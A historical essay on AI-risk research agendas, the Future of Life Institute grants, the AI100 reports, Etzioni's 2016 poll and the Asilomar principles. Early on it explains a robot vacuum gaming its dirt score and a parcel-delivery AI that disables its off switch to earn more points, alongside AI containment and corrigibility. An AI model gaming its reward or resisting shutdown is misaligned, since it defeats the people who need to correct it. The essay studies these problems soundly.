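**Validity** is the question of whether the engineers built the right system. The agenda's example, from a textbook that Russell co-wrote, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the room holds 100 grams of dirt, cleaning it up once earns 100 points. A robot that empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt ten times earns 1,000, but the room is no cleaner. A proof that this robot maximises its score would be correct but useless. Rewarding a clean floor solves the problem here, but no one has a formal definition of "desirable" for checking such rules in general. One alternative is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system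 watches what people do and infers what they want.

**Security** usually means keeping outsiders from manipulating a system. For the long run, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also calls for defences against the system itself, in case researchers fail to solve validity and control. It suggests studying "containers" that limit what an AI can affect. Containment is difficult because a useful AI has to give people answers, and every answer can affect the world. If no container can hold every possible AI, the paper suggests that it may work better to design an AI and its container together, so that engineers can use what they know of the AI's weaknesses.

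**Control** research studies whether people can fix a system that they have built wrongly. Imagine an AI that scores one point for each parcel it delivers. It has time to deliver 100 parcels but predicts that its operators will switch it off after 40. If disabling the switch takes as long as five deliveries, it can score 95 instead of 40 by doing so, which gives it a reason to resist even if it has no fear of death. Giving it points for being switched off does not obviously help, because with a large enough reward it would try to get itself switched off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it does not resist correction, and "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" said that both theoretical and practical work on corrigibility looked feasible.

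"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" defends the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. If the research costs C, a disaster would cost L, the chance of disaster is p, and the research removes a fraction r of that chance, then the research is worth funding when p × r × L is greater than C. With invented values of $10 million for C, $10 trillion for L and one in a thousand for r, any p above 0.1 per cent is enough, so a person who thought disaster very unlikely could still support the agenda.

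The sum depends just as much on r, but the insurance analogy is weak here. An insurance policy pays out whatever started the fire, while research done in 2015 might be useless for an AI whose design nobody had yet thought of. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also quotes famous scientists who were wrong to call something impossible, such as Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. All these examples are of scientists who were too pessimistic, but the history of AI also includes forecasts that predicted progress far too early.

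The agenda presents itself as a natural continuation of the AAAI panel's work, and its section on control quotes the panel at length. The quotation includes the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion, but an ellipsis replaces the part most relevant to that section, where Horvitz and Selman reported scepticism about a large-scale loss of control.

Some people called the agenda "anti-AI". The authors rejected the label and argued that AI researchers have a duty to ensure their work benefits society. Later meetings, including one in Singapore in 2025, have produced similar agendas.

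### The money

On 15 January 2015, CSER (2015) announced that Musk, one of its advisers, had given $10 million for research on safe and beneficial AI. Most of the money was for technical work, and the rest was for fields such as economics, law and ethics. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reprints a statement in which Musk said he made the donation because leading AI researchers were saying that safety was important and he agreed with them.

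The Future of Life Institute ran the programme and offered about $6 million in a first round. According to the institute's *AI grant results* (2015), it received about 300 applications for some $100 million in total, and reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals. On 1 July the institute announced 37 winners, about one applicant in eight, and awarded them about 7% of the money requested by all applicants.

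The Open Philanthropy Project added $1,186,000 because it thought the first $6 million would leave good proposals unfunded. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains the decision. (GiveWell, a charity evaluator, shared staff with Open Philanthropy.)

The Future of Life Institute's annual report puts the total for the round at $7.1 million, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts it at $6.5 million. The individual amounts in the annual report add up to $6.7 million. The table sorts these amounts by main subject, though several projects could go in more than one row.

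| Subject | Grants | Total | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research on AI systems | 25 | $4.03 million | Russell on aligning AI with human values |
| Research centre | 1 | $1.50 million | Bostrom's centre on AI strategy |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $0.45 million | Wallach's workshops on responsible development |
| Law, ethics and weapons | 3 | $0.38 million | Heather Roff on human control of weapons |
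| Forecasting and strategy | 3 | $0.27 million | Katja Grace's AI Impacts |
| Economics | 1 | $0.08 million | Michael Webb on the transition to an AI economy |

Economics is the first topic in the agenda and took up a quarter of the conference, but it received about 1 per cent of the grant money, or 2 per cent if a grant for a summit on the future of work is included. The largest grant went to a joint centre. According to Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the centre would help make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute on smarter-than-human AI.

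### What the grants changed

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme a year and a half into the projects. The institute reported that grantees had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. These counts of activity do not show what the same people would have done without the money.

The review addresses that question, although its evaluators had reasons to be generous. Dewey, one of the two main evaluators, had co-written the agenda and helped run the grant programme before joining Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff read the review before publication. Its judgement was still mixed. Dewey thought that four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and that nine others were promising and probably would not have happened without the funding. Eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out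 how to do the most good, and these people would quite likely have pursued similar projects anyway. Open Philanthropy had also grown more worried that some researchers were relabelling their existing work as safety research without changing it.

The clearest sign of wider influence is that a programme director at the National Science Foundation, a major American research funder, contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for including similar language in a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy suspected that the grants might also have influenced a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence.

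In a few cases the money clearly paid for something new. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that the institute's $49,310 and a smaller grant would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. Dietterich said that his grant would start work on how an AI can act cautiously when it meets "unknown unknowns", things its designers never anticipated. It is harder to credit the agenda with MIRI's project on corrigible agents. MIRI cited the agenda to justify the project, but the agenda had cited MIRI's earlier papers on the same problem.

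The first round also somewhat under-represented deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which underlies today's leading AI systems. GiveWell noted this gap and suspected that small budgets were partly to blame. The institute had told finalists that a $100,000 project stood a much better chance than a $250,000 one, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew.

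### The complaint about funders

A sceptic could argue that a funder-backed agenda creates its own supporters. Tallinn paid for the conference, the conference produced the agenda, Musk paid for research on the agenda, and the researchers who took the money then had a reason to call the subject important. Fourteen of the 37 grant leaders are on the conference's attendee list, and their grants come to $3.6 million, just over half of the total, including $1.5 million for Bostrom's centre. The two largest project grants went to Russell and Rossi, who were both on the organising committee. GiveWell also disclosed many friendships and working ties between its own staff and the applicants, including a shared house.

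The early signers had no public offer of money when they signed. The Register was reporting on the letter and its signatories by 12 January, three days before the announcement of Musk's gift, although Musk had spoken at the conference and some guests may have hoped for it. Even if all 300 lead applicants signed, more than 8,000 other people signed without applying for money.

Sixteen reviewers assessed the proposals, and 23 of the 37 project leaders who won grants had not been on the conference guest list. GiveWell, which saw the rejected proposals, thought that the panel had judged on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or established safety researchers. Open Philanthropy was not a neutral observer, because its adviser Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, sat on the panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four of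 those won grants.

Many of the winners' careers also did not depend on this money. Dietterich was president of AAAI and received $200,000, a modest sum for a senior computer scientist. When Etopia News (2015) asked him how the grants related to AAAI, he said that one of the association's purposes was to promote the responsible use of AI. He had an interest in saying so, but he had also helped found the field of machine learning and little needed the institute's approval.

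The reply is more convincing about the letter than about what came after it. The early signatures are reasonably independent evidence that researchers wanted this work done, but a grantee's later enthusiasm is not. If Open Philanthropy was right about relabelled projects, some grantees may have taken the money for research they had already planned, without becoming supporters at all.

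## 2014–2021: The One Hundred Year Study and its first two reports

In December 2014, a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference, Stanford University launched the One Hundred Year Study (AI100). Eric Horvitz had decided that many of the questions the AAAI panel discussed in 2009 were too large for a single meeting, so he proposed a study lasting at least a century. He and his wife, Mary Horvitz, endowed the study, according to GeekWire. In slides from 2016, Horvitz wrote that the endowment would fund it for as long as Stanford exists.

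An endowed study does not depend on new funders each year, but its original donor can still shape it. Horvitz wrote the memo that set out the project's topics, and he sat on its governing committee until 2019. In a 2015 talk, Grosz, the committee's first chair, called the memo the "Donors' Framing Memo".

Horvitz told The New York Times, in an article excerpted in the blog post *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!*, that he was not convinced by recent warnings about machines escaping human control. He still thought scientists had to address people's anxieties, "even if the anxieties are unwarranted". Sebastian Thrun, who had also sat on the 2009 panel, told the same newspaper that AI was taking over and that a few humans might still be in charge, but "less and less".

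### How the study works

In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) listed 18 topics, from privacy and warfare to neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Under loss of control, he distinguished a slow, insidious route to uncontrollable AI from a fast one. Under psychology, he asked what lies behind fears of superintelligence and how popular stories contribute to them. Under outreach, he asked whether anxiety about loss of control might slow or stop research that would otherwise help people.

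In the memo, Horvitz also predicted that delays in putting useful AI to work, which were already causing deaths in healthcare, would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had raised about AI. He may have been right, but he wrote this before the study had appointed anyone to study the question.

When Grosz presented the project to AI researchers in 2015, she expanded on six of the topics. These included the safe behaviour of autonomous systems and the harm that anxiety about loss of control might do to research, but not loss of control itself. She also gave the audience an exercise in which one group had to name a costly or catastrophic outcome of AI and suggest how the field could make it less likely.

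A standing committee with rotating membership runs AI100. Every five years it recruits a study panel and writes the panel's instructions, known as the charge. The panel works for about a year and then publishes a report. Horvitz noted in another version of the memo that the committee can also order special studies between reports.

Many of the same people served on the 2009 panel and in AI100. Four of the seven members of the first standing committee had been on that panel: Grosz, Alan Mackworth, Tom Mitchell and Horvitz. The other three were Deirdre Mulligan, Yoav Shoham and Russ Altman, a bioengineer at Stanford. The committee chose Peter Stone, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin and another 2009 panellist, to chair the first study panel. Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe, who had also been on the 2009 panel, joined him. In total, 2009 panellists filled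 9 of the 24 places on the committee and the study panel.

This overlap gave the project continuity, but it also made the 2016 conclusion about catastrophe less than fully independent of the 2009 one. David McAllester, who had chaired the 2009 subgroup on loss of control and expected an intelligence explosion eventually, was on neither the panel nor the committee. Tambe, who had chaired the subgroup on short-term disruption, was on the panel and later joined the committee.

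### The 2016 panel and its charge

The committee had expected to spend several years shaping the project. It dropped that plan within months because AI was entering daily life so quickly, and put together a panel of 17 people by the autumn of 2015. Thirteen worked at universities. The other four were Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research, Astro Teller of X (Google's laboratory for ambitious projects) and Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle.

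Most panel members were AI researchers, and the rest were what AI100 calls "AI-savvy scholars" of law, political science, policy and economics. Only Kraus, in Israel, and Shivaram Kalyanakrishnan, in India, worked outside North America. Parkes, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the lawyer Ryan Calo had attended the Puerto Rico conference, but the panel included nobody from the existential-risk institutes represented there. Grosz and Stone later conceded that haste had left the panel less diverse in geography and field than they wanted, and said some readers had noticed.

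The committee asked the panel to describe how AI might affect life in a typical North American city by 2030. The panel picked eight areas: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, poor communities, policing and security, work, and entertainment. Military uses were outside the scope. The committee had considered other plans, including a survey of the whole field, but chose cities because many AI technologies would affect people's lives there together. It limited the scope to North America because the panel had no time to study how much cities vary around the world.

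The members brainstormed online, drafted their sections in a single day in February 2016 and agreed on the main messages at a meeting in July. The acknowledgements thank Grosz for mediating between "two large, very passionate committees", so there was evidently some argument, but they do not explain what it was about. The report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, came out on 1 September.

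### "No cause for concern"

The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Unlike the chairs of the 2009 panel, it gave a reason. Nobody had built a machine that could sustain long-term goals and intentions by itself, and the members thought nobody was likely to soon. They also thought near-term systems were unlikely to choose to hurt people, though people could certainly use AI to hurt each other.

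This judgement about the period up to 2030 was within the panel's remit, and the word "imminent" limits it properly. However, the panel's reason supports only part of the conclusion. It counts against the danger of a machine turning on people for purposes of its own, but not against the one described in the research agenda from Puerto Rico, in which an AI resists being switched off simply because it can't finish its assigned task otherwise. The limits of AI in 2016 were probably better evidence. The panel's members stressed that each application took years of specialised work and that no existing approach amounted to general-purpose AI.

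The overview of the report goes much further. There the panel wrote that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The words "on the horizon" fit the charge, but "probably even possible" is a claim about all future time, which the committee had not asked for, and the overview gives no argument for it. It is also hard to square with the panel's own account of intelligence a few pages later. There the members put calculators and human brains on one spectrum, on which they differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality but not in kind. If that is right, it is unclear why the human brain should be near the top of what is possible. (A kinder reading is that the panel meant only the robots in films, since the sentence begins "Unlike in the movies".)

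The committee's charge to the panel left out much of what people had disagreed about in Puerto Rico. The committee did not ask how likely human-level AI was after 2030, whether people could keep control of it, or what research would help them do so. It also did not ask about military AI, one of the more obvious routes to a large disaster. The report therefore contains little about whether AI could ever cause a catastrophe, apart from one unsupported phrase.

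Grosz and Stone described another filter in 2018. The panel had deliberately given little weight to views it considered too optimistic or pessimistic, because it wanted a balanced and sober assessment by people at the heart of the field. This is a reasonable way to write a readable guide to urban AI, but it means the report's moderate tone is not evidence against the pessimists, because the panel had discounted their views before it started writing. In 2018, Grosz and Stone still described general-purpose AI as "science fiction".

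The panel's two main recommendations to policymakers were that governments at every level acquire technical expertise in AI, and that public and private funders spend more on research into its fairness, security, privacy and effects on society. The members also wanted outside academics, government experts and journalists to be able to take AI systems apart and check them. They worried more about bad regulation than about too little, and warned that fear and suspicion could slow AI down or drive it underground, which would also delay work on making it safe.

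GeekWire kept the panel's time limit when it told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares "at least for the next 15 years". Grosz and Stone say the AI100 report helped shape White House workshops on AI and the reports that came out of them. It may have influenced those reports, but it seems to have come too late to shape the workshops, because the White House was already reviewing their results on the day AI100 published.

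### Etzioni's poll and the reply to it

On 20 September 2016, less than three weeks after the report came out, Etzioni published an article in *MIT Technology Review* criticising Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and discussing a poll he had organised. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI had sent an anonymous questionnaire in March to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for important work in AI, usually over at least ten years. Its only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41 per cent) replied.

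| Answer | Share of replies | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni added the last two rows and concluded that 92.5 per cent of respondents considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". According to the article's subtitle, few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity. He also printed some of the Fellows' comments, and BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats several of them. One Fellow wrote that superintelligence would take far more than 25 years and most likely centuries, "but not never". Another called Bostrom a professional scaremonger and compared him to Donald Trump.

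He also had technical reasons for his scepticism. Carmichael (2016) reports in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition* that Etzioni's institute had offered a $50,000 prize for a program that could pass a school science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. No entrant scored above 60 per cent, even though the test used only the multiple-choice questions. Etzioni argued that programs which beat people at Go or speech recognition had succeeded through narrow engineering, and that nobody knew how to turn them into a system that could reason about many subjects.

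Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, who had co-written the Puerto Rico research agenda, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the poll had not asked about a threat. Russell had good grounds to object to Etzioni's reading of the answers, because he was one of the 54 Fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years" and he thought the risk serious enough to work on. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close, and he suspected that experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates.

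Dafoe and Russell also compared the poll with a survey that had asked about harm. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, found that experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. Those surveyed included people at a conference on AGI, who were much more likely to respond than the others and expected human-level AI sooner. Dafoe and Russell therefore used only the group of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be bad on balance or extremely bad, where "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe. Because the two outcomes were combined, the result does not show how much of the 15 per cent was for catastrophe.

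Etzioni needed two further assumptions to get from "not within 25 years" to "not a threat". One was that someone who picks a late date considers an early one negligible. But a person who puts the chance of superintelligence within 25 years at 20 per cent should still tick "more than 25 years" if the form allows only one answer. If all 54 Fellows in that row put the chance at 20 per cent, the six in the row above put it at 60 per cent, and the 20 who said "never" put it at zero, the average across the 80 replies would be 18 per cent. If the 54 had put it at 1 per cent instead, the average would be about 5 per cent, but the published table would be the same.

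He also had to assume that a danger more than 25 years away is not a danger. Dafoe and Russell answered that, by this logic, nobody should worry about the worst effects of climate change. Of the four possible answers, only "never" rules out a threat from superintelligence. Twenty Fellows chose it, a quarter of those who replied and about a tenth of those the AAAI asked. Dafoe and Russell observed that the same table could have run under the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

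They did not really refute a more modest version of Etzioni's argument. If superintelligence is centuries away, research done now may be useless by the time it arrives, and researchers would do better to work on problems they understand. Whether this holds depends on whether the 54 Fellows meant 30 years or 300, but the form did not let them say. Carmichael reports that many would have chosen "several centuries" if they could, which would support Etzioni's case, but gives no figures.

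A larger survey of AI researchers from the same year gives some support to both sides. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 48 per cent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12 per cent wanted less. But the survey also asked about the specific problem of AI systems pursuing badly chosen goals. Slate Star Codex, a blog, reports that 63 per cent of respondents thought work on it was less valuable, or much less valuable, than work on other problems in the field. Taken together, the answers suggest that many researchers in 2016 accepted that there was a risk and did not think it urgent. (The survey also found that senior and highly cited researchers gave much the same dates as everyone else, so polling only distinguished Fellows probably did not distort Etzioni's results much.)

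By the end, the two sides were closer than their headlines suggested. On 2 November Etzioni said he had apologised to Bostrom for quoting the Trump comparison, and agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He had also signed the 2015 open letter and told Carmichael that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years. He mainly disputed the urgency, and a poll about dates is at least relevant to that.

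### The 2021 panel

The standing committee changed its approach for the second report in response to criticism of the first. It grew to 13 members, with more expertise in ethics and the social sciences, and Stone took over as chair. It reviewed more than 100 proposals for preparatory workshops and funded two. One was about using AI to predict what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, and the other about AI in caring for people.

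The committee then recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, to chair a new panel of 17. Only Julie Shah, a roboticist at MIT, had been on the 2016 panel, and only Craig Boutilier of Google had been on the 2009 panel. Two of the workshop organisers, Morgan Currie and Karen Levy, also joined. Because of the pandemic, the members never met in person.

Horvitz had remarked that it takes two points to define a line, and the committee wanted later panels to be able to add more points, so it gave Littman's panel 12 "standing questions" that later panels would answer again. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) notes that the panel answered these along with two questions from the workshops. The members also annotated the 2016 report to show what had changed. The standing questions were an improvement on 2016, because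 readers can compare answers to the same question more easily than reports on different subjects.

In the preface to AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the committee describes the authors as "firmly rooted within the field of AI" and says they offer an "insider's" perspective. The committee defines insiders as both the people who create AI algorithms and those who study the algorithms' influence on society for a living, so the panel could include scholars of law, sociology, political science and economics. Including social scientists reduced the problem of AI researchers judging their own field, at least on questions about bias or jobs. It helped less on questions about loss of control, because few of the people who studied that subject full time were on the panel.

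Toby Walsh, a member of the panel, made a larger claim for AI100 than the preface did. In Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021), he called it "effectively the IPCC for the AI community", after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Both bodies report periodically on a whole field. But the IPCC has hundreds of authors, and governments approve its summaries line by line, while a privately endowed committee chose the 17 people who wrote for AI100. That committee also commented on everything from the report's tone to individual words. Littman's panel said differences of opinion were not uncommon and thanked Stone for negotiating "clever solutions" to them, but it did not say what they were.

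### The dangers the panel put first

AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) answers one of the study's standing questions. Its second sentence says that the implications of "losing meaningful control" become more concerning as AI systems grow more capable and as society builds them into its infrastructure. The panel then mentions research on AI that relies less on explicit objectives, which people easily specify wrongly, and notes that AI could make it easier to spy and kill at scale. After these few sentences, the panel discusses dangers it calls subtler for the rest of its answer.

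The panel first warned of techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can solve any social problem, when it is only a tool. It cited Amazon, which in 2018 dropped a program for screening job applicants because the program had learned from the company's past hiring data to prefer men. The panel also worried that judges would treat a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk as a fact. It discussed discrimination in medicine and the threat of AI-generated disinformation to democracy.

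The medical section includes a case that is also relevant to loss of control. The health company Optum had a program that picked out patients for extra care. Its designers left out race, but they had it predict each patient's cost to the health system as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. At the same level of medical need, the system spent an average of $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on white patients, so the program tended to rank Black patients as less in need.

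The program did what its designers specified, but they had specified the wrong thing. The Puerto Rico agenda had described the same kind of mistake in its robot vacuum cleaner example, and Dafoe and Russell had given it as the reason to fear a superintelligence. The panel correctly classed the Optum case as discrimination, but did not connect it to the panel's own opening remark about badly specified objectives. Nor did it ask what would happen if a much more capable system had the same fault and people could not easily correct it. Axios also missed the connection when it contrasted "sci-fi worries" about ultra-intelligent machines with the larger concern that AI might not work as intended.

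The word "pressing" in the question partly explains the order of the answer, because it favours harms that are already happening. A panel that thought AI had a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone in 2070 could still consistently put biased hiring software first. The answer is therefore weak evidence of how likely the panel's members thought a catastrophe was, though it is good evidence of what they thought people should deal with in 2021.

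### What it said about superintelligence

The word "superintelligence" appears in neither the answer on dangers nor the answer on general AI. In the latter, AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, the panel reports three kinds of progress. Programs could now learn from raw text by predicting missing words, so people no longer had to label every example. Programs were also getting better at learning several tasks without forgetting earlier ones, and at carrying skills from one task to another. The panel singled out the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as a promising tool for building more general systems.

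Its overall judgement was still cautious. The members called these advances early steps and said the important missing ingredient was common sense, which includes understanding cause and effect and seeing that two situations are alike. They thought AI was "very far from human abilities" in these areas, and might never reach general intelligence unless it was more closely tied to the physical world. The answer cites the work of Melanie Mitchell, a panel member who specialised in how machines draw analogies. Insiders at a company training large language models might well have stressed something else.

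Unlike the 2016 panel, the 2021 panel did not call superhuman machines improbable or say that AI was no threat. Its members gave no date or probability for human-level AI, and in their answers on general AI and on dangers, they did not discuss what would follow if someone built it. In AI100's *Conclusions* (2021), they wrote that the field had reached an inflection point and that it was now urgent to think seriously about the risks that the broad use of AI was already revealing.

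The panel came closest to a position on long-term control when it wrote that researchers should recognise that "complete autonomy is not the eventual goal for AI systems". It wanted AI to work alongside people, with clear lines of communication between human and automated decision-makers. This advice about what to build protects people only if the builders follow it, and the panel had noted in its answer on general AI that many researchers were already trying to create systems with the full flexibility of human intelligence.

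## 2017–2019: The Asilomar conference and the 90 per cent rule

The Future of Life Institute held its second large conference, Beneficial AI, at Asilomar from 5 to 8 January 2017, four months after the first AI100 report. Its 2015 conference had led to a list of research problems. This time the organisers wanted a statement about how people ought to develop AI. According to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the purpose was to discern the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist".

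### Who was there

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names 156 people and marks one more face in the group photograph with a question mark. At least two speakers, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, are missing from the list, so about 160 people probably attended. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018) puts attendance at almost 1,000, and Blue and Hogan put it at over 1,000. Both figures are far too high and may come from the number of people who later signed the principles.

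The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes the institute's conferences as "invite-only". Its account of this one gives no criteria for choosing the guests, but past ties clearly mattered. The institute had just held a workshop for its research grant winners, and 25 of the winners who spoke there are also on the conference list, making up about one guest in six. Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and the investor Alexander Tamas, three of the five sponsors, were also guests.

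The guests came from more fields than in 2015. They included the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke on policy. Industry was strongly represented by Larry Page and Eric Schmidt of Google, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Tom Gruber of Apple, and Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. There were few public officials, although Jason Matheny, who ran a research agency for the US intelligence services, was on a panel. Baidu, a search company, was the only Chinese organisation listed in the programme.

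Eight members of the 2009 AAAI panel attended the Asilomar conference, as did the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Oren Etzioni also attended, along with Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, his opponents in the dispute over his 2016 poll.

One of the five half-day sessions was on superintelligence. The others were opening talks and sessions on the economy, building human-level AI, and law and ethics. Etzioni and LeCun sat on the morning panel on human-level AI, but Hassabis was the only one of its eight members who also joined the main panel on superintelligence that afternoon. The sceptics still took part from elsewhere in the room. MIRI reported in its newsletter that its director, Nate Soares, had an exchange with LeCun during a later panel on technical safety.

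Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, told the Future of Life Institute that the meeting was very different from other AI conferences he had attended, because it brought economists and ethicists together with technologists. He joked that if Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, travelled back in time to do the most damage to AI safety, it might choose Asilomar in January 2017.

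### From old reports to 23 principles

The organisers began drafting the principles well before the conference. They read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and made a long list of opinions on how people should manage the technology. They looked for overlaps, simplified what they could, and turned the result into a set of principles. Then they asked attendees in a survey for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily.

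At Asilomar, small groups went through the new list. The programme had two-hour slots for group work after lunch on the Friday and the Saturday, so each guest had perhaps four hours for the task. The groups improved some principles, added several new ones, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle.

Finally, the organisers surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. A survey probably puts less pressure on dissenters than the show of hands the biologists used in 1975. The organisers kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of participants. Gizmodo Australia reported that the discussions were often contentious but eventually produced a high level of consensus.

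Taken literally, the rule required support from 90 per cent of those present, or 144 of 160 people. But the organisers did not publish how many people answered the final survey, and they may have meant 90 per cent of the answers. If 110 people answered, 99 supporters would have been enough, or 62 per cent of those present. People who disliked the exercise were probably the most likely to skip the survey, which would have made support look higher than it was.

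The Future of Life Institute's account also gives no vote counts and no list of rejected principles. Some wording must have been rejected, because the groups had written rival versions of several principles and the final list has only one version of each. It is unknown whether any subject was dropped entirely. If a demanding version of a principle failed, a milder one could still reach 90 per cent, and readers would see only the milder one.

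### The five principles on catastrophe

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has five principles on research, 13 on ethics and values, and five on "longer-term issues". Only the last five relate to catastrophe.

| Principle | What a supporter accepts | What a supporter can still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 19. Capability caution | Experts disagree, so nobody should make strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI | That AI will ever match people |
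| 20. Importance | Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care | That the change is likely, or near |
| 21. Risks | People must work to reduce risks, especially catastrophic ones, in proportion to their expected impact | Any particular estimate of that impact |
| 22. Recursive self-improvement | AI designed to improve or copy itself in a way that could lead to rapid growth needs strict safety and control measures | That anyone can build such a system |
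| 23. Common good | People should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | That anyone can, or should, develop it |

None of the five principles contains a date or a probability. Most are conditional, so a person can accept them while being sure that the condition will never be met. A guest who thought superintelligence impossible could still agree that it should benefit everybody. The 2009 panel had reported scepticism about an intelligence explosion, and its members could support strict controls on self-improving AI eight years later without changing their minds.

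People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can also agree on the principle on risks, which says that effort should be commensurate with expected impact. Expected impact is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one guest puts the chance that AI kills all eight billion people at one in ten, and another puts it at one in ten million. The first expects 800 million deaths on average and the second expects 800. Both can accept the principle, even though the first might want a worldwide emergency programme and the second a few research grants.

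Two signers gave nearly opposite reasons for supporting capability caution, a difference that a tally of votes does not record. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything, so of course he agreed. But the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, supported it because he wanted researchers to prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI "will become maximally capable".

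The agreement still limited what its supporters could claim. Four months earlier, the AI100 panel had written that superhuman robots were probably not possible. Anyone who accepted capability caution had to give up confident claims of that kind. Three members of the AI100 panel (Etzioni, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ryan Calo) were at Asilomar, but their votes are not public. Supporters of the principle on risks can no longer dismiss catastrophe as a subject unfit for serious people, and they have to say how large they think the risk is.

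The principle on self-improvement covers systems "designed to" improve or copy themselves. A company could therefore build AI to write ordinary software, use it to speed up its own AI research, and argue that the principle did not apply.

### How the guest list can decide a vote

A 90 per cent rule can make the choice of guests more important when a sentence is contested, even though nothing can pass without support from nearly everyone present.

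Suppose that a share f of the guests worry about catastrophe and support a text at rate a, while everyone else supports it at rate b. The text passes if

fa + (1 − f)b ≥ 0.9

If the worried guests are the keener group, so that a is larger than b, then f must be at least (0.9 − b) / (a − b).

Suppose all the worried guests and half of the others support a hypothetical statement, "AI could plausibly cause human extinction this century", so a is 1 and b is 0.5. To reach 90 per cent support, f must be at least 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 per cent. The results for a room of 160 people are as follows.

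| Worried guests | Other guests | Supporters | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | 24 | 148 | 92.5% | Kept |
| 128 | 32 | 144 | 90.0% | Kept |
| 126 | 34 | 143 | 89.4% | Dropped |
| 112 | 48 | 136 | 85.0% | Dropped |

Between the second row and the third, the organisers replace two of the 160 guests. Nobody changes their mind, but support for the principle falls below 90 per cent, so it is no longer part of the conference's consensus. Support is higher in the first row, but replacing ten guests there would also exclude the principle.

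The effect depends on the gap between a and b. If the organisers reword the sentence as "if AI could cause human extinction, people should work to prevent it", perhaps 98 per cent of the worried guests and 93 per cent of the others will support it. Both figures are above 90 per cent, so the sentence now passes with any mixture of the two groups, even if no worried guests attend. Conditional wording therefore makes a text's approval depend less on who is invited, but it leaves out what the two groups disagree about.

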